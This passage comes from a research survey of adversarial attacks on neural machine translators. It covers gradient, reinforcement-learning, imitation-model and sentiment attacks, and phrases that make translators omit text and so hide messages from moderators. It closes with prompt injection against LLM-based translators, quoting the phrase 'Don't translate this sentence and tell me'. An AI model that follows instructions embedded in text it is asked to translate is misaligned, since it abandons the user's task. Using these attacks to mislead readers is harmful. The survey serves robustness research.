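which gives more weight to R. A wrong ending or a misspelling costs only part of a word, but a synonym with different letters still earns almost nothing. METEOR does recognise synonyms, but needs word lists for each language.

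COMET is a family of neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. A recent member, xCOMET, gives scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect translation. It can also compare a translation with its source, without a reference.

Michel and colleagues tested the three older measures against people. Annotators rated how similar 900 pairs of French sources and 1,200 pairs of English translations were in meaning, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal and well formed). The correlations with their ratings were:

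| Texts | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, original and altered source | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English, reference and translation | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF agreed best with human judgement, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is only moderate. In the French test, a third of the altered sentences contained misspellings, which suits a character-based measure like chrF. When the attack replaced words with their neighbours in the embedding space, the correlations for the three measures were much closer together (0.534, 0.584 and 0.606).

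### One success and one failure

Michel and colleagues illustrate the criterion with two French sentences that they altered by swapping letters, using chrF as the similarity score. In the first, some people reinvest their money directly in more lawsuits. The altered version began "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement", which is easy enough to read, and its similarity to the original was 0.81. The LSTM translator under attack had turned the original into a clumsy but complete English sentence, but its output for the altered version was little more than the French words "de plus". The relative drop in translation quality was 0.84. Adding this to the similarity score gives 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

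The second sentence, "C'était en Juillet 1969", became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", but the relative drop was 0. With a source similarity of 0.54, the total was 0.54 and the attack failed. Both the relative drop and the source similarity are questionable. The damaged translation lost the month, but it matched the reference at least as well by chrF because the reference begins "This is". The two small misspellings lowered the source similarity a lot because the sentence has only four words.

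Over whole test sets, the attack used the HotFlip estimate to change three words per sentence. The victims were LSTM and Transformer translators from French, German and Czech into English. (The Transformer is the type of network that BERT and most later translators use.) These are the average results for French with word-based models, with the relative drop measured by chrF:

| Allowed replacements | LSTM: source similarity | LSTM: relative drop | LSTM: total | Transformer: total |
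|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ten nearest words in the embedding space | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Misspellings by swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Only the misspellings consistently passed. Substituting nearby words failed on average for every language pair and model that Michel and colleagues tried, partly because the neighbours came from the translator's own embeddings, where closeness does not reliably indicate similar meaning. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attack replaced "pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). But chrF also scores misspellings higher than synonyms, and Michel and colleagues found that METEOR rated the neighbour substitutions as closer to the original in German and Czech, though not in French.

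### Spelling noise

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) had already drawn attention to machine translation systems' weakness for misspellings in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They misspelled the source text without searching for the most damaging errors, then measured BLEU. They swapped two inner letters of each word, scrambled all the letters, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and used them wherever they had one for a word, which was 40% of the words in the German test set.

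The victims for German were char2char, which reads and writes single characters, Nematus, which uses pieces of words, and charCNN, which builds a vector for each word from its letters. All translated into English:

| Victim model | Clean text | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
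| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |

Results for French and Czech were similar. Google Translate's score on French also fell, from 43.3 to 16.7, when the input contained real errors. Running Google's spell-checker before translating raised the French score only to 21.4 and lowered the Czech score slightly.

Belinkov and Bisk also tested translation models on a well-known internet text that scrambles the middle letters of words but keeps the first and last letters in place. A German speaker translated the text without trouble, despite never having seen it before. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, while char2char's output twice included the claim that Cambridge was "one of the most important features" of Cambridge.

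Few real documents have errors in 40% of their words, so these scores exaggerate the everyday problem, although Belinkov and Bisk also found large drops at lower noise levels. The models date from 2017, and newer translation models handle random noise better. Training on misspelled text also helps. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that this training recovered 20% to 50% of the BLEU lost to real errors.

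### Training an agent to attack

Spell-checkers catch many misspellings, so later attacks replaced words with other words. Zou and colleagues trained a neural network, the agent, to choose which ones by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The agent works through a source sentence from left to right:

1. At each token, it decides whether to replace it. A replacement comes from the token's nearest neighbours in the victim's embedding space, at most 12 of them.
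2. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. The agent earns a small reward at each step for which the answer is yes. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, the attempt ends with a penalty.
3. If the agent reaches the end, the victim translates the altered sentences, and the agent earns a larger reward for the relative drop in BLEU.

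The two networks take turns learning, so the discriminator gets better at spotting bad substitutions as the agent's substitutions improve. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card. Once trained, the agent needs only source sentences, not gradients or reference translations.

Zou and colleagues compared it with Michel and colleagues' gradient attack, set to change 20% of the tokens. People rated how much of the source's meaning each attack had kept, on the same scale of 0 to 5:

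| Translation | Victim model | BLEU before | BLEU, gradient attack | Meaning kept | BLEU, agent | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Transformer (words) | 41.16 | 33.46 | 3.23 | 33.72 | 3.73 |
| Chinese–English | Transformer (word pieces) | 44.06 | 35.52 | 3.88 | 35.48 | 3.79 |
| Chinese–English | Recurrent network | 40.90 | 32.94 | 3.79 | 31.58 | 3.81 |
| English–German | Transformer | 29.05 | 18.29 | 3.69 | 19.29 | 3.79 |
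| English–German | Recurrent network | 25.35 | 19.42 | 3.81 | 21.27 | 3.95 |
| English–French | Transformer | 34.7 | 23.01 | 3.74 | 21.33 | 3.78 |
| English–French | Recurrent network | 32.6 | 22.7 | 3.80 | 22.3 | 3.87 |

The agent kept slightly more meaning than the gradient attack in six of the seven tests and lowered BLEU by about the same amount. It is also more practical because nobody has to tune how many tokens it changes. When the gradient attack changed 40% of the tokens instead, its meaning scores mostly fell to around 3. A score of 3 means that the details differ, and a 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some wording is unnatural, so many details may have changed even at the agent's average of about 3.8.

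The agent's best examples are still convincing. One Chinese sentence says that 40 million voters will choose the seventh president of the French Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The agent wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with the digits 5 and 7 instead of Chinese characters, and swapped a few other words for equivalents. The Transformer translated the result as saying that the voters would elect "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". The gradient attack changed the 16 candidates to 6 and the president to a foreign minister. Because these changes altered the meaning of the source, the different translation was much weaker evidence of an error.

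In another sentence, the agent changed only the suffix of the word for the perpetrator, and the person whom the Yemeni authorities had detained became "the victim" in the translation. The agent attacked such suffixes unusually often, along with numbers and the names of people, places and organisations.

Small changes can also improve a translation. Zou and colleagues reversed the reward and found that replacing a Chinese full stop with a dash made the model include a minister's name it had left out. This method improved many individual sentences but not translation quality overall.

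### Translating there and back

Zhang and colleagues object to scoring the translation of an altered source sentence against the original reference translation. In one of their examples, a Chinese sentence says that high technology has promoted the development of several regions. An attack changed the sentence to say that the high-level leadership had promoted their growth. The model translated the new sentence faithfully, but BLEU against the original reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86, so the attack would count as a great success.

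Their solution is to translate each text into the other language and back. Let f be the victim and g a separate model that translates in the opposite direction. The adversarial effect is

E(x, x′) = BLEU(x, g(f(x))) − BLEU(x′, g(f(x′)))

This compares each source with its own reconstruction, so it needs no reference translation. If f translates x′ well and g is reliable, g(f(x′)) should be close to x′.

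The attack, WSLS, searches for substitutions that make E as large as possible. It takes ten candidates per word from a masked language model's embeddings and filters them with a grammatical parser. A greedy search then repeatedly makes the most damaging swap until it has replaced 20% of the words. Finally, WSLS restores one changed word at a time and tries swaps elsewhere. To save time, it prioritizes words with high saliency, defined as 1 minus the probability that the masked model assigns to the word in its context. Unlike the saliency in PWWS, this requires no queries to the victim model.

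| Translation | Victim model | BLEU of reconstruction before | Average fall in BLEU | Average percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Recurrent network | 47.3 | 43.5 | 93.9% |
| Chinese–English | Transformer | 62.1 | 57.5 | 95.6% |
| English–German | Transformer | 61.9 | 54.6 | 92.2% |
| English–Russian | Transformer | 57.6 | 49.9 | 92.5% |

The greedy search produced nearly all of the attack's effect. Restoring and retrying added 0.3 to 1.7 BLEU points to that effect, and in one test raised the time per sentence from about three minutes to eight. The altered texts also affected commercial translators the attack had never queried. Reconstruction scores on Chinese fell from 41.8 to between 17 and 19 for Baidu, and from 38.2 to about 15 for Bing.

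These large falls in BLEU don't prove that the translations were bad, because the return model can also contribute to them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their English-to-Chinese return model on the same test collections that they attacked, so it had probably learned to reproduce the original sentences but could not have learned the altered ones. This can't fully explain the falls, which were almost as large for German and Russian, where they had tuned the return models on earlier test sets. A more general problem is that a model may translate a strange word sensibly, but the return model then chooses a more normal word, which lowers the BLEU score.

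An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how this could happen. The altered Chinese says that the World Health Organization wants to prevent outbreaks of diseases, and that "these patients" may cause thousands of deaths. Bing's English translation says the outbreaks can cause thousands of deaths, which is probably what a reader would take the Chinese to mean. They present this as a successful attack, and they report no human ratings that would show how common such cases are.

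### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, returned to gradients and made similarity and fluency part of the search. Their white-box attack minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_lm

The terms are averages over tokens:

- **Damage to the translation:** L_adv is the average log-probability that the victim gives to each token of the reference, provided that it has produced the earlier ones correctly. Lowering it makes the correct translation less likely.
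- **Distance from the source:** L_sim is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between each original token and the token now in its place. An unchanged token adds nothing, so this term favours changing few tokens.
- **Improbable wording:** L_lm is the average negative log-probability of the altered source under a language model of the GPT-2 type.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues set α to 20 and β to 1.8. They compute the similarities with the language model's embeddings because the translator's embeddings capture meaning less reliably, as the "interrogez" example suggests.

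TransFool moves the token embeddings directly, whereas GBDA adjusts token probabilities. Each step shifts every embedding slightly in the direction that lowers L, then finds the nearest real token. Most embeddings are still closest to their original token, but a few have moved far enough to match a different one. TransFool translates each new sentence and stops when BLEU is at most 40% of its original value or after 500 steps. Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful if BLEU has fallen by more than half.

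They attacked two Transformer translators, Marian and the multilingual mBART50. For comparison, they ran Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack and an adapted version of Seq2Sick, an attack designed to control particular words in the output.

| Translation | Victim model | TransFool success | Nearest-neighbour success | Seq2Sick success | TransFool: BLEU drop | TransFool: chrF drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
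| English–French | Marian | 69.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% | 57% | 23% |
| English–German | Marian | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 65% | 23% |
| English–Chinese | Marian | 73.8% | 31.1% | 28.8% | 74% | 31% |
| English–French | mBART50 | 60.7% | 30.8% | 25.5% | 53% | 22% |
| English–German | mBART50 | 62.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 61% | 22% |
| English–Chinese | mBART50 | 57.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 67% | 26% |

TransFool changed between 8% and 14% of the tokens, fewer than either of the other two attacks, and its sentences were usually more fluent. On English–French with Marian, their perplexity was 182, compared with 390 for the nearest-neighbour attack. TransFool was slower, taking about 26 seconds per sentence instead of 1.5.

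The measured damage depends heavily on the metric. BLEU fell by more than half on average, but chrF, which had agreed better with human judgement, fell by less than a third. BLEU falls quickly because one wrong word breaks up to four four-word sequences, and the program also uses BLEU to decide when to stop. For English–French with Marian, where the sentence encoder's similarity score is 0.85, the total under Michel and colleagues' criterion is 1.42 with BLEU and only 1.08 with chrF.

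TransFool also has the problem of scoring translations of altered sentences against references for the original sentences. In "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers", it replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". In Marian's French translation, Quebec had 5,000 drivers and was part of the country's biggest experiment, but the phrase "the most eager" was missing. That is a real error, since changing a place name should not make a phrase disappear. But BLEU would also have lowered the score of a perfect translation for containing "Québec", and the new sentence makes a different claim from the original. Such changes must have contributed to some of the 69% of successes.

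The attack transfers well to other translation models. Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed gradients on Marian but tested the attack on mBART50, where it succeeded on 70.2% of the English–French sentences with 27 queries each. WSLS succeeded on 56.2%, with 1,423 queries each and nearly twice as many changed tokens. Gradients from an English–German model still worked against an English–French model on about 60% of sentences, which suggests that some of the weaknesses lie in how the models process English.

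### Making harder test sets

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods for a different purpose, to make translation tests harder. The best translators now score nearly the same on standard tests, so it is hard to tell which is better. The paper's method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), rewrites the test sentences to increase their difficulty.

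ATO attacks translators indirectly, using gradients from Sentinel, a network that predicts from the source text alone how well models will translate it. ATO lowers both this predicted quality and a penalty for ungrammatical text. It shortlists token replacements using HotFlip's estimate and combines them using a beam of 50 texts. A third term keeps the texts in the beam similar to one another, but nothing keeps them similar to the original.

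The simpler version, ATO-Direct, replaces one to three whole words and returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity. ATO-TwoPhase may replace any token, including pieces of words. Its first phase makes the text as hard as possible, and its second phase repairs the wording by lowering perplexity. Kalikman and colleagues give an example that starts with "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned this into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase produced "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

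By the definition of an adversarial example, this is a failure, since almost nothing of the source meaning is left. But a sentence in a test set doesn't have to keep its old meaning, as long as the new sentence has a correct translation. Kalikman and colleagues translated 200 sentences into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic with the models NLLB-200, TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash. They scored the results with xCOMET, which compares each translation with its own source and so avoids outdated reference translations. For a set of 25 sentences, people rated the English texts and NLLB's translations from 1 to 5. The "two words by prompt" row comes from asking the language model Qwen2.5 to replace two words with harder ones.

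| English text | Perplexity | Average xCOMET | Grammaticality | Plausibility | Human rating of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 ± 0.31 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 ± 0.29 |
| Two words by prompt | 119.4 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 ± 0.29 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 ± 0.32 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 ± 0.28 |

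ATO-TwoPhase lowered average xCOMET from 0.93 to 0.82. The drop was 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, so the texts were also harder for the stronger models. But the human evidence for worse translations is weak, because the 95% intervals overlap, at about 3.5 to 4.1 for the original texts and about 3.1 to 3.7 for the ATO-TwoPhase texts.

The loss of grammar is much clearer. Human ratings of grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4, where 2 means major problems, although perplexity was as low as for the originals. The second phase optimises perplexity directly, and evidently finds texts to which a language model assigns high probability despite their poor grammar.

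As a control, reported in the paper's appendix, Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words at random with other common words. Averaged over the same three models and five languages, these texts scored about 0.75 on xCOMET, lower than ATO-TwoPhase's 0.82. Damaging a sentence is therefore an easy way to get a low score, and the search is worthwhile only if its texts make much more sense than random ones. Nobody rated the random texts, so it is unclear how large that advantage is.

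The harder texts also did little to separate the two strongest models, TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash. Both averaged about 0.94 or 0.95 on the original sentences, and they averaged 0.86 and 0.84, respectively, on the ATO-TwoPhase texts. NLLB fell further behind both, but it was already the weakest on the original sentences.

The examples of NLLB's errors are more informative than the averages. The model often translates a meaningless phrase as if it had a meaning. One altered text has the phrase "will not mince to people who already have Type 1 diabetes", describing some methods, and the German translation is that the methods are not helpful to them. The model translated "A sorry investment" into Spanish as an investment that at first seemed to be a failure. It also leaves out words that don't fit, such as "run" in "run interests of our athletes" and "joist" in a sentence about a manufacturer's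 lifetime "joist", where the original presumably had "warranty".

A human translator would also have to guess at some of these phrases, and might well make the same repairs. But because the output is fluent, a reader who knows only the target language can't tell that the source was odd.

One news text describes a woman who laughed as she filmed a fight, and then two employees of the Dollywood theme park who tried to stop it. NLLB translated the first sentence correctly before ATO-TwoPhase altered it. Afterwards, its Spanish version left the woman out and began with the two employees, even though the altered sentence was only slightly awkward and still easy to understand. Kalikman and colleagues suspect that the altered tokens produce internal vectors so unlike those seen in training that the model skips the whole passage, but they did not test this.

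## Attacks that control particular words in a translation

Making a translation worse is easy. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped two letters in each word of a German test set, random swaps lowered BLEU to 4.74 and swaps chosen with gradients lowered it to 4.94, so the gradients didn't help. They argued that a specific goal is a better test of an attack. An attack with such a goal is also a more realistic threat, because translating "good morning" as "attack them" does more harm than translating it as "fish bicycle".

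An attacker might try to do any of the following:

- remove a word from the translation, such as "not"
- insert a chosen word, such as "war"
- replace one word with another, such as "helps" with "arrests"
- get a translation that shares no words with the original one.

An attacker can trivially succeed at all of these attacks by changing the source to match the desired translation. If the attacker writes "dog" in an English sentence, a good translator will put *Hund* in the German. The attack exposes an error only if a correct translation of the altered source would not contain the change the attacker wanted. Most published success rates were calculated without checking for this.

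### Seq2Sick

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked an English-to-German LSTM translator with full access to its parameters. For a translation with no overlap, let s_t be the word at position t of the original translation, and z_t(y) the score that the model now gives to word y at that position. The loss is

L = Σ_t max{ −ε, z_t(s_t) − max_{y≠s_t} z_t(y) }

Each term is positive while the old word has the highest score and negative once another word scores higher. When the new word's lead reaches ε, the term stops falling and the program works on the other positions.

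To insert keywords k₁, k₂ and so on, the loss is

L = Σ_i min_t max{ −ε, max_{y≠k_i} z_t(y) − z_t(k_i) }

The minimum over t lets the keyword appear wherever it fits most easily. Suppose the translation has four positions, and the best word at each leads *Hund* by 6.1, 2.3, 0.8 and 5.0 (invented figures). The loss is then 0.8, and the program works on the third position. To avoid putting two keywords in the same place, the program ignores any position where a keyword already has the top score.

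The search shifts the embedding x_i of each source word by some amount δ_i and minimises

L + λ₁ Σ_i ‖δ_i‖ + λ₂ Σ_i min_w ‖x_i + δ_i − w‖

where w runs over the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. The first penalty, called a group lasso, makes most of the shifts exactly zero, so most words stay as they are. A penalty on squared lengths would instead have moved nearly every word a little. The second penalty keeps the shifted embeddings close to real words. After each gradient step, the program also projects every embedding onto the nearest real word. When Cheng and colleagues searched freely and looked for the nearest words only at the end, all 100 of their attempts to insert keywords into a text summary failed.

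They tested the translator on 500 short sentences, which averaged 11.5 words. The last column gives the BLEU score between the original and altered sources, where 1 means they are identical.

| Goal | Success rate | Words changed | Source BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

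When given three keywords to insert, the attack changed nearly half of the sentence. The published examples also raise doubts about the other results. To insert *Hund* and *sitzt* ("dog" and "sits"), the attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The new source contains "dog", so a correct translation would include *Hund*.

In one example of a translation with no overlap, the attack changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water", but the German translations of both sentences contain *Wasser* ("water"). The attack counted as a success because the test compared only words in the same position, and *Wasser* had moved one place to the right.

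To check whether their changes preserved meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran an online sentiment classifier on 500 altered news sentences from their summarization experiments. The sentiment changed in only 2.2% of them. This is very weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because a sentence about swim trunks and a sentence about a dog can easily have the same sentiment.

They also concluded that sequence models are more robust than image classifiers, because readers can see word changes and because a translator has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, some of which it may never produce. These are good reasons, but no experiment compared the two kinds of model directly. The conclusion also doesn't cover text classifiers, whose inputs are just as discrete as a translator's. Cheng and colleagues did find that the success rate with one keyword was 17% lower against a Transformer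 that reads word pieces.

### Muting and inserting words with misspellings

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models that take individual characters as input and output whole English words. To remove a word from the translation, their program raises the model's loss on that word alone. To replace it with another word, the program lowers the loss on the new word. In both cases, it uses gradient estimates to choose which characters to change, insert, delete or swap, and it edits up to 20% of the text.

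They didn't allow edits that produce another real word. If *Nacht* ("night") becomes *nackt* ("naked"), the translator should write "naked", so the change in the output would prove nothing. They also measured whether the rest of the translation survived. With T for the original translation, T′ for the new one and T\* for an ideal result that differs from T only in the chosen word, an attack had to reach

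BLEU(T, T′) / BLEU(T, T\*) ≥ α

A higher α means that less of the surrounding text may change.

Gradients helped far more here than in attacks meant only to damage the translation in general. To remove a word from a translation of German, the gradient-based attack changed 1.9 characters on average, while random edits changed 6.5. It also used about 1,900 queries per attack instead of 7,800. Replacing a word with a chosen one was harder than removing it, even when the new word was the one the translation model ranked second for that position. When the new word ranked hundredth, the attack succeeded less than a tenth as often as when it ranked second.

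In one German sentence, the attack changed *Psychotherapeut* to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the translation described the man as a psychopath instead of a therapist. A German reader could probably still work out the word. In a sentence about war, the attack replaced *Wettbewerb* ("competition") with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which the model translated as "throwaway planet". No reader could recover the original meaning from that string, so it has no correct translation. The model also translated poorly before the attack, describing the psychotherapist, who also makes violins, as a "wizard maker".

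### Attacking a commercial translator through a copy

A commercial translator does not reveal its gradients. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song got around this by building copies of the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran:

1. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and collected the German translations.
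2. They trained a Transformer on these pairs to imitate the service. On a standard news test, each copy's BLEU score was within 0.6 points of the original's (31.5 against 32.0 for Google).
3. They chose a word in the copy's translation and a wrong word to put in its place. They then used the copy's gradients to shortlist source tokens that would make the wrong word more likely, tested the shortlist on the copy, and repeated this until the word changed.
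4. They sent the altered sentence to the real service to see whether it made the same mistake.

The first step is the most expensive. At official prices, the translations would have cost about $12,800 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. The researchers estimated that collecting them automatically from a free web page would cost only about $10 in computing time.

This procedure produced the example in which changing 100°F to 102°F put 22°C in the German text. Both the copy and Google's own service made this error.

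For a more systematic test, the researchers took 200 sentences and tried to replace a random German word in each translation with its opposite:

| Service | Success on the copy | Share of those successes that worked on the service | Success on the service, out of all 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |

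The attacks that fooled the copies changed between 10% and 13% of the source tokens on average. Using copies seems to matter, since only 8.8% of the successful attacks on a model trained on ordinary translation data instead of Google's output also worked on Google.

To rule out the trivial solution, they did not let the attack insert the opposite word or its listed synonyms into the source. This precaution is useful, but an attack can still reverse a statement, for example by changing a neighbouring word. They report no human ratings of whether the 200 sources kept their meaning, so some of the successes may be correct translations of changed sentences.

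They also searched for phrases that make a translator omit text. Bing dropped one string of odd words and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 texts, including sentences such as "the revolution begins at 6pm". *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) reduces the addition to a single word, which it finds with gradients, and gives an example that worked on the commercial translator DeepL. Such attacks don't have the trivial solution, because the hidden sentence is still in the source and a correct translation would include it. An attacker could use them to get a message past a moderator who reads only the translation.

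All the published examples against Google, Bing and Systran worked in April 2020. The researchers told the three companies about them, so the same sentences may have stopped working soon afterwards.

### Inserting a keyword with a language model's help

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to insert keywords into a translation with less damage to the source. Like Seq2Sick, the attack shifts embeddings and projects them onto real tokens, but it measures the distance between tokens with a language model's embeddings, as TransFool does. At every step, it also recalculates where the keyword is closest to having the top score. Keeping that position fixed sharply reduced the success rate.

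The attacks targeted Marian translators on 1,000 news sentences per language. One keyword was the word for "war" (*guerre* in French, *Krieg* in German). The others were the translator's second, tenth or hundredth choice at the easiest position.

| Keyword | French: new attack | French: Seq2Sick | German: new attack | German: Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
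| Second choice | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Tenth choice | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| Hundredth choice | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The new attack always inserted the keyword in more than 75% of sentences. It succeeded more often with the hundredth choice than with the second, the opposite of what Ebrahimi and colleagues found. The paper does not explain why, though the attack changed the source more for less likely words. In the French task, average similarity between the original and altered sources fell from 0.91 for the second choice to 0.84 for the hundredth.

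The paper's example shows why a high success rate may not mean many errors. An English sentence says that no money from a "rescue package" should go on "additional bureaucracy". The attack changed "bureaucracy" to "workforce", and the French for "rescue package" changed from *plan de sauvetage* to *programme de sauvetage*. This counted as a success because the keyword was *programme*. But both French phrases are acceptable and the model translated "workforce" correctly, so the only real change in meaning came from the attack's edit to the English sentence.

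This is probably common with second choices, since a translator's second choice is often a synonym of its first. "War" is a more convincing keyword, but the attack's loss doesn't prevent the attack from adding a word that means "war" to the source. The similarity scores for "war" were also the lowest in the experiment, 0.83 for French and 0.77 for German.

*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) proposes a stricter test, in which an attack must leave a chosen source word unchanged and succeeds if changes to other words make that word's correct translation disappear. In the "rescue package" sentence, for example, an attack could alter "bureaucracy" but would have to make the translation of "rescue" disappear. This stops an attack from succeeding by simply replacing the chosen word, but it doesn't guarantee a valid example, because a word's correct translation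 can depend on its neighbours. If "river bank" becomes "savings bank", the German for "bank" should change from *Ufer* to *Bank*.

### Changing the sentiment of a translation

An attacker may only want the translation to give the wrong impression, whatever words it uses. A seller, for example, might want reviews to sound better in another language. *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Raina and Gales, 2023) combines sentiment analysis with translation by running a sentiment classifier on the translator's output. The attack deletes each source word in turn, measures how much the sentiment of the translation changes, and replaces the most influential words with synonyms. The altered source must keep its sentiment label, and its perplexity must stay below 1.5 times the average for the dataset.

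The attacks targeted Facebook's 2019 translation systems on news text. When the goal was positive sentiment, the share of German-to-English translations that the classifier labelled positive rose by more than 30% (presumably percentage points), and the results for negative sentiment were similar. For Russian to English, the rise was less than 20%.

One German sentence describes a footballer who "unluckily" (*unglücklich*) put the ball in his own net. The attack replaced the word with *deplorabel*, a rare word for "deplorable", and the translator left it out. The classifier's positive score rose from 8% to 61%. Omitting this one negative word probably caused most of the increase.

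A Russian example is less convincing because the attack changed the meaning of the source, and the translation only reflected that change. The original says that a treaty should open Skopje's path to NATO and the EU. The attack added a phrase meaning "for the good of", and the English translation then said that the deal would pave the way for Skopje "to benefit NATO and the EU". The positive score rose from 21% to 48%.

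Raina and Gales had three volunteers check samples of the texts. The volunteers found the sentiment unchanged in all of the English sources, 98% of the Russian ones and 96% of the German ones. They could tell altered sources from originals only about half the time, no better than by guessing. For German and Russian, however, they also had English versions from Google Translate, which could have hidden grammatical errors. The altered football sentence has *für die Beschluss*, with the wrong gender, and the Russian one has a similar mistake. The volunteers also checked whether the sentiment had changed, not the meaning, and the Skopje sentence shows that a source's meaning can change while its sentiment stays the same.

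Such an attack can fool the sentiment classifier instead of the translator. To test for this, the volunteers labelled the translations. They agreed with the classifier on 93% of ordinary translations from German and 89% of those from altered sources, so people noticed most of the shifts too.

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) presents a similar attack called ACT, built from TextFooler and BAE. It stops only when the translation's label has changed by a clear margin and the BLEU score between the old and new translations is below 0.4. The BLEU condition is meant to ensure that the translation itself has changed. A separate classifier then judges success. Against Marian's English-to-French model on SST-2, the TextFooler version succeeded on 40.2% of sentences. TransFool changed the label of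 only 10.2% and an untargeted version of Seq2Sick only 2.1%, though neither was designed to do this.

In one example, ACT changed "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film". "Goofy" is not a synonym for "entertaining", but it is hardly an insult, and Marian translated it as *complètement dégueulasse* ("completely disgusting").

It is harder to tell how many of the other successes were like this. French speakers labelled the translations of 80 successful attacks, and the paper reports 71.3% agreement with "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)". Taken literally, this would mean that most translations had kept the original sentiment and that the attack had mainly fooled the classifier. But the paper treats the figure as agreement with the classifier's new labels, which would mean that about 57 of the 80 translations had changed sentiment. The paper doesn't resolve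 this contradiction.

### Tests on newer translators

No one seems to have published a repeat of the word-replacement experiments on the commercial translators of 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer services mainly with untargeted attacks, which make translations worse without trying to control what they say. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports relative BLEU drops of up to 0.64 on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate, with access only to the translations. In another untargeted attack, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite whole texts to make them harder to translate. Average COMET quality fell from 0.63 to 0.48, but the translators were two older open models, NLLB and Helsinki.

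*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies targeted attacks to speech, altering audio to control the output of Meta's Seamless models. It finds that success depends on the language of the translation and very little on the language of the recording. However, making small changes to a sound wave avoids the main difficulty of attacking text, so the result is not good evidence about word substitutions.

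Attackers can also control the output of translators based on large language models by putting instructions in the text to be translated. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) put "Don't translate this sentence and tell me" in front of questions. General-purpose language models answered 46% of the questions instead of translating them, compared with 14% for commercial online translators.

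Google's service has since become more like the first group. According to commenters on the LessWrong thread *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, Google Translate began using a version of Google's Gemini language model in December 2025. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported in February that the service's Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text, while its Classic mode did not. By 10 February, at least one commenter on the thread could no longer reproduce this behaviour. The 22% transfer rate from 2020 was measured on a system that Google has since at least partly replaced, so it doesn't show how often the same attack would work now.

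## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

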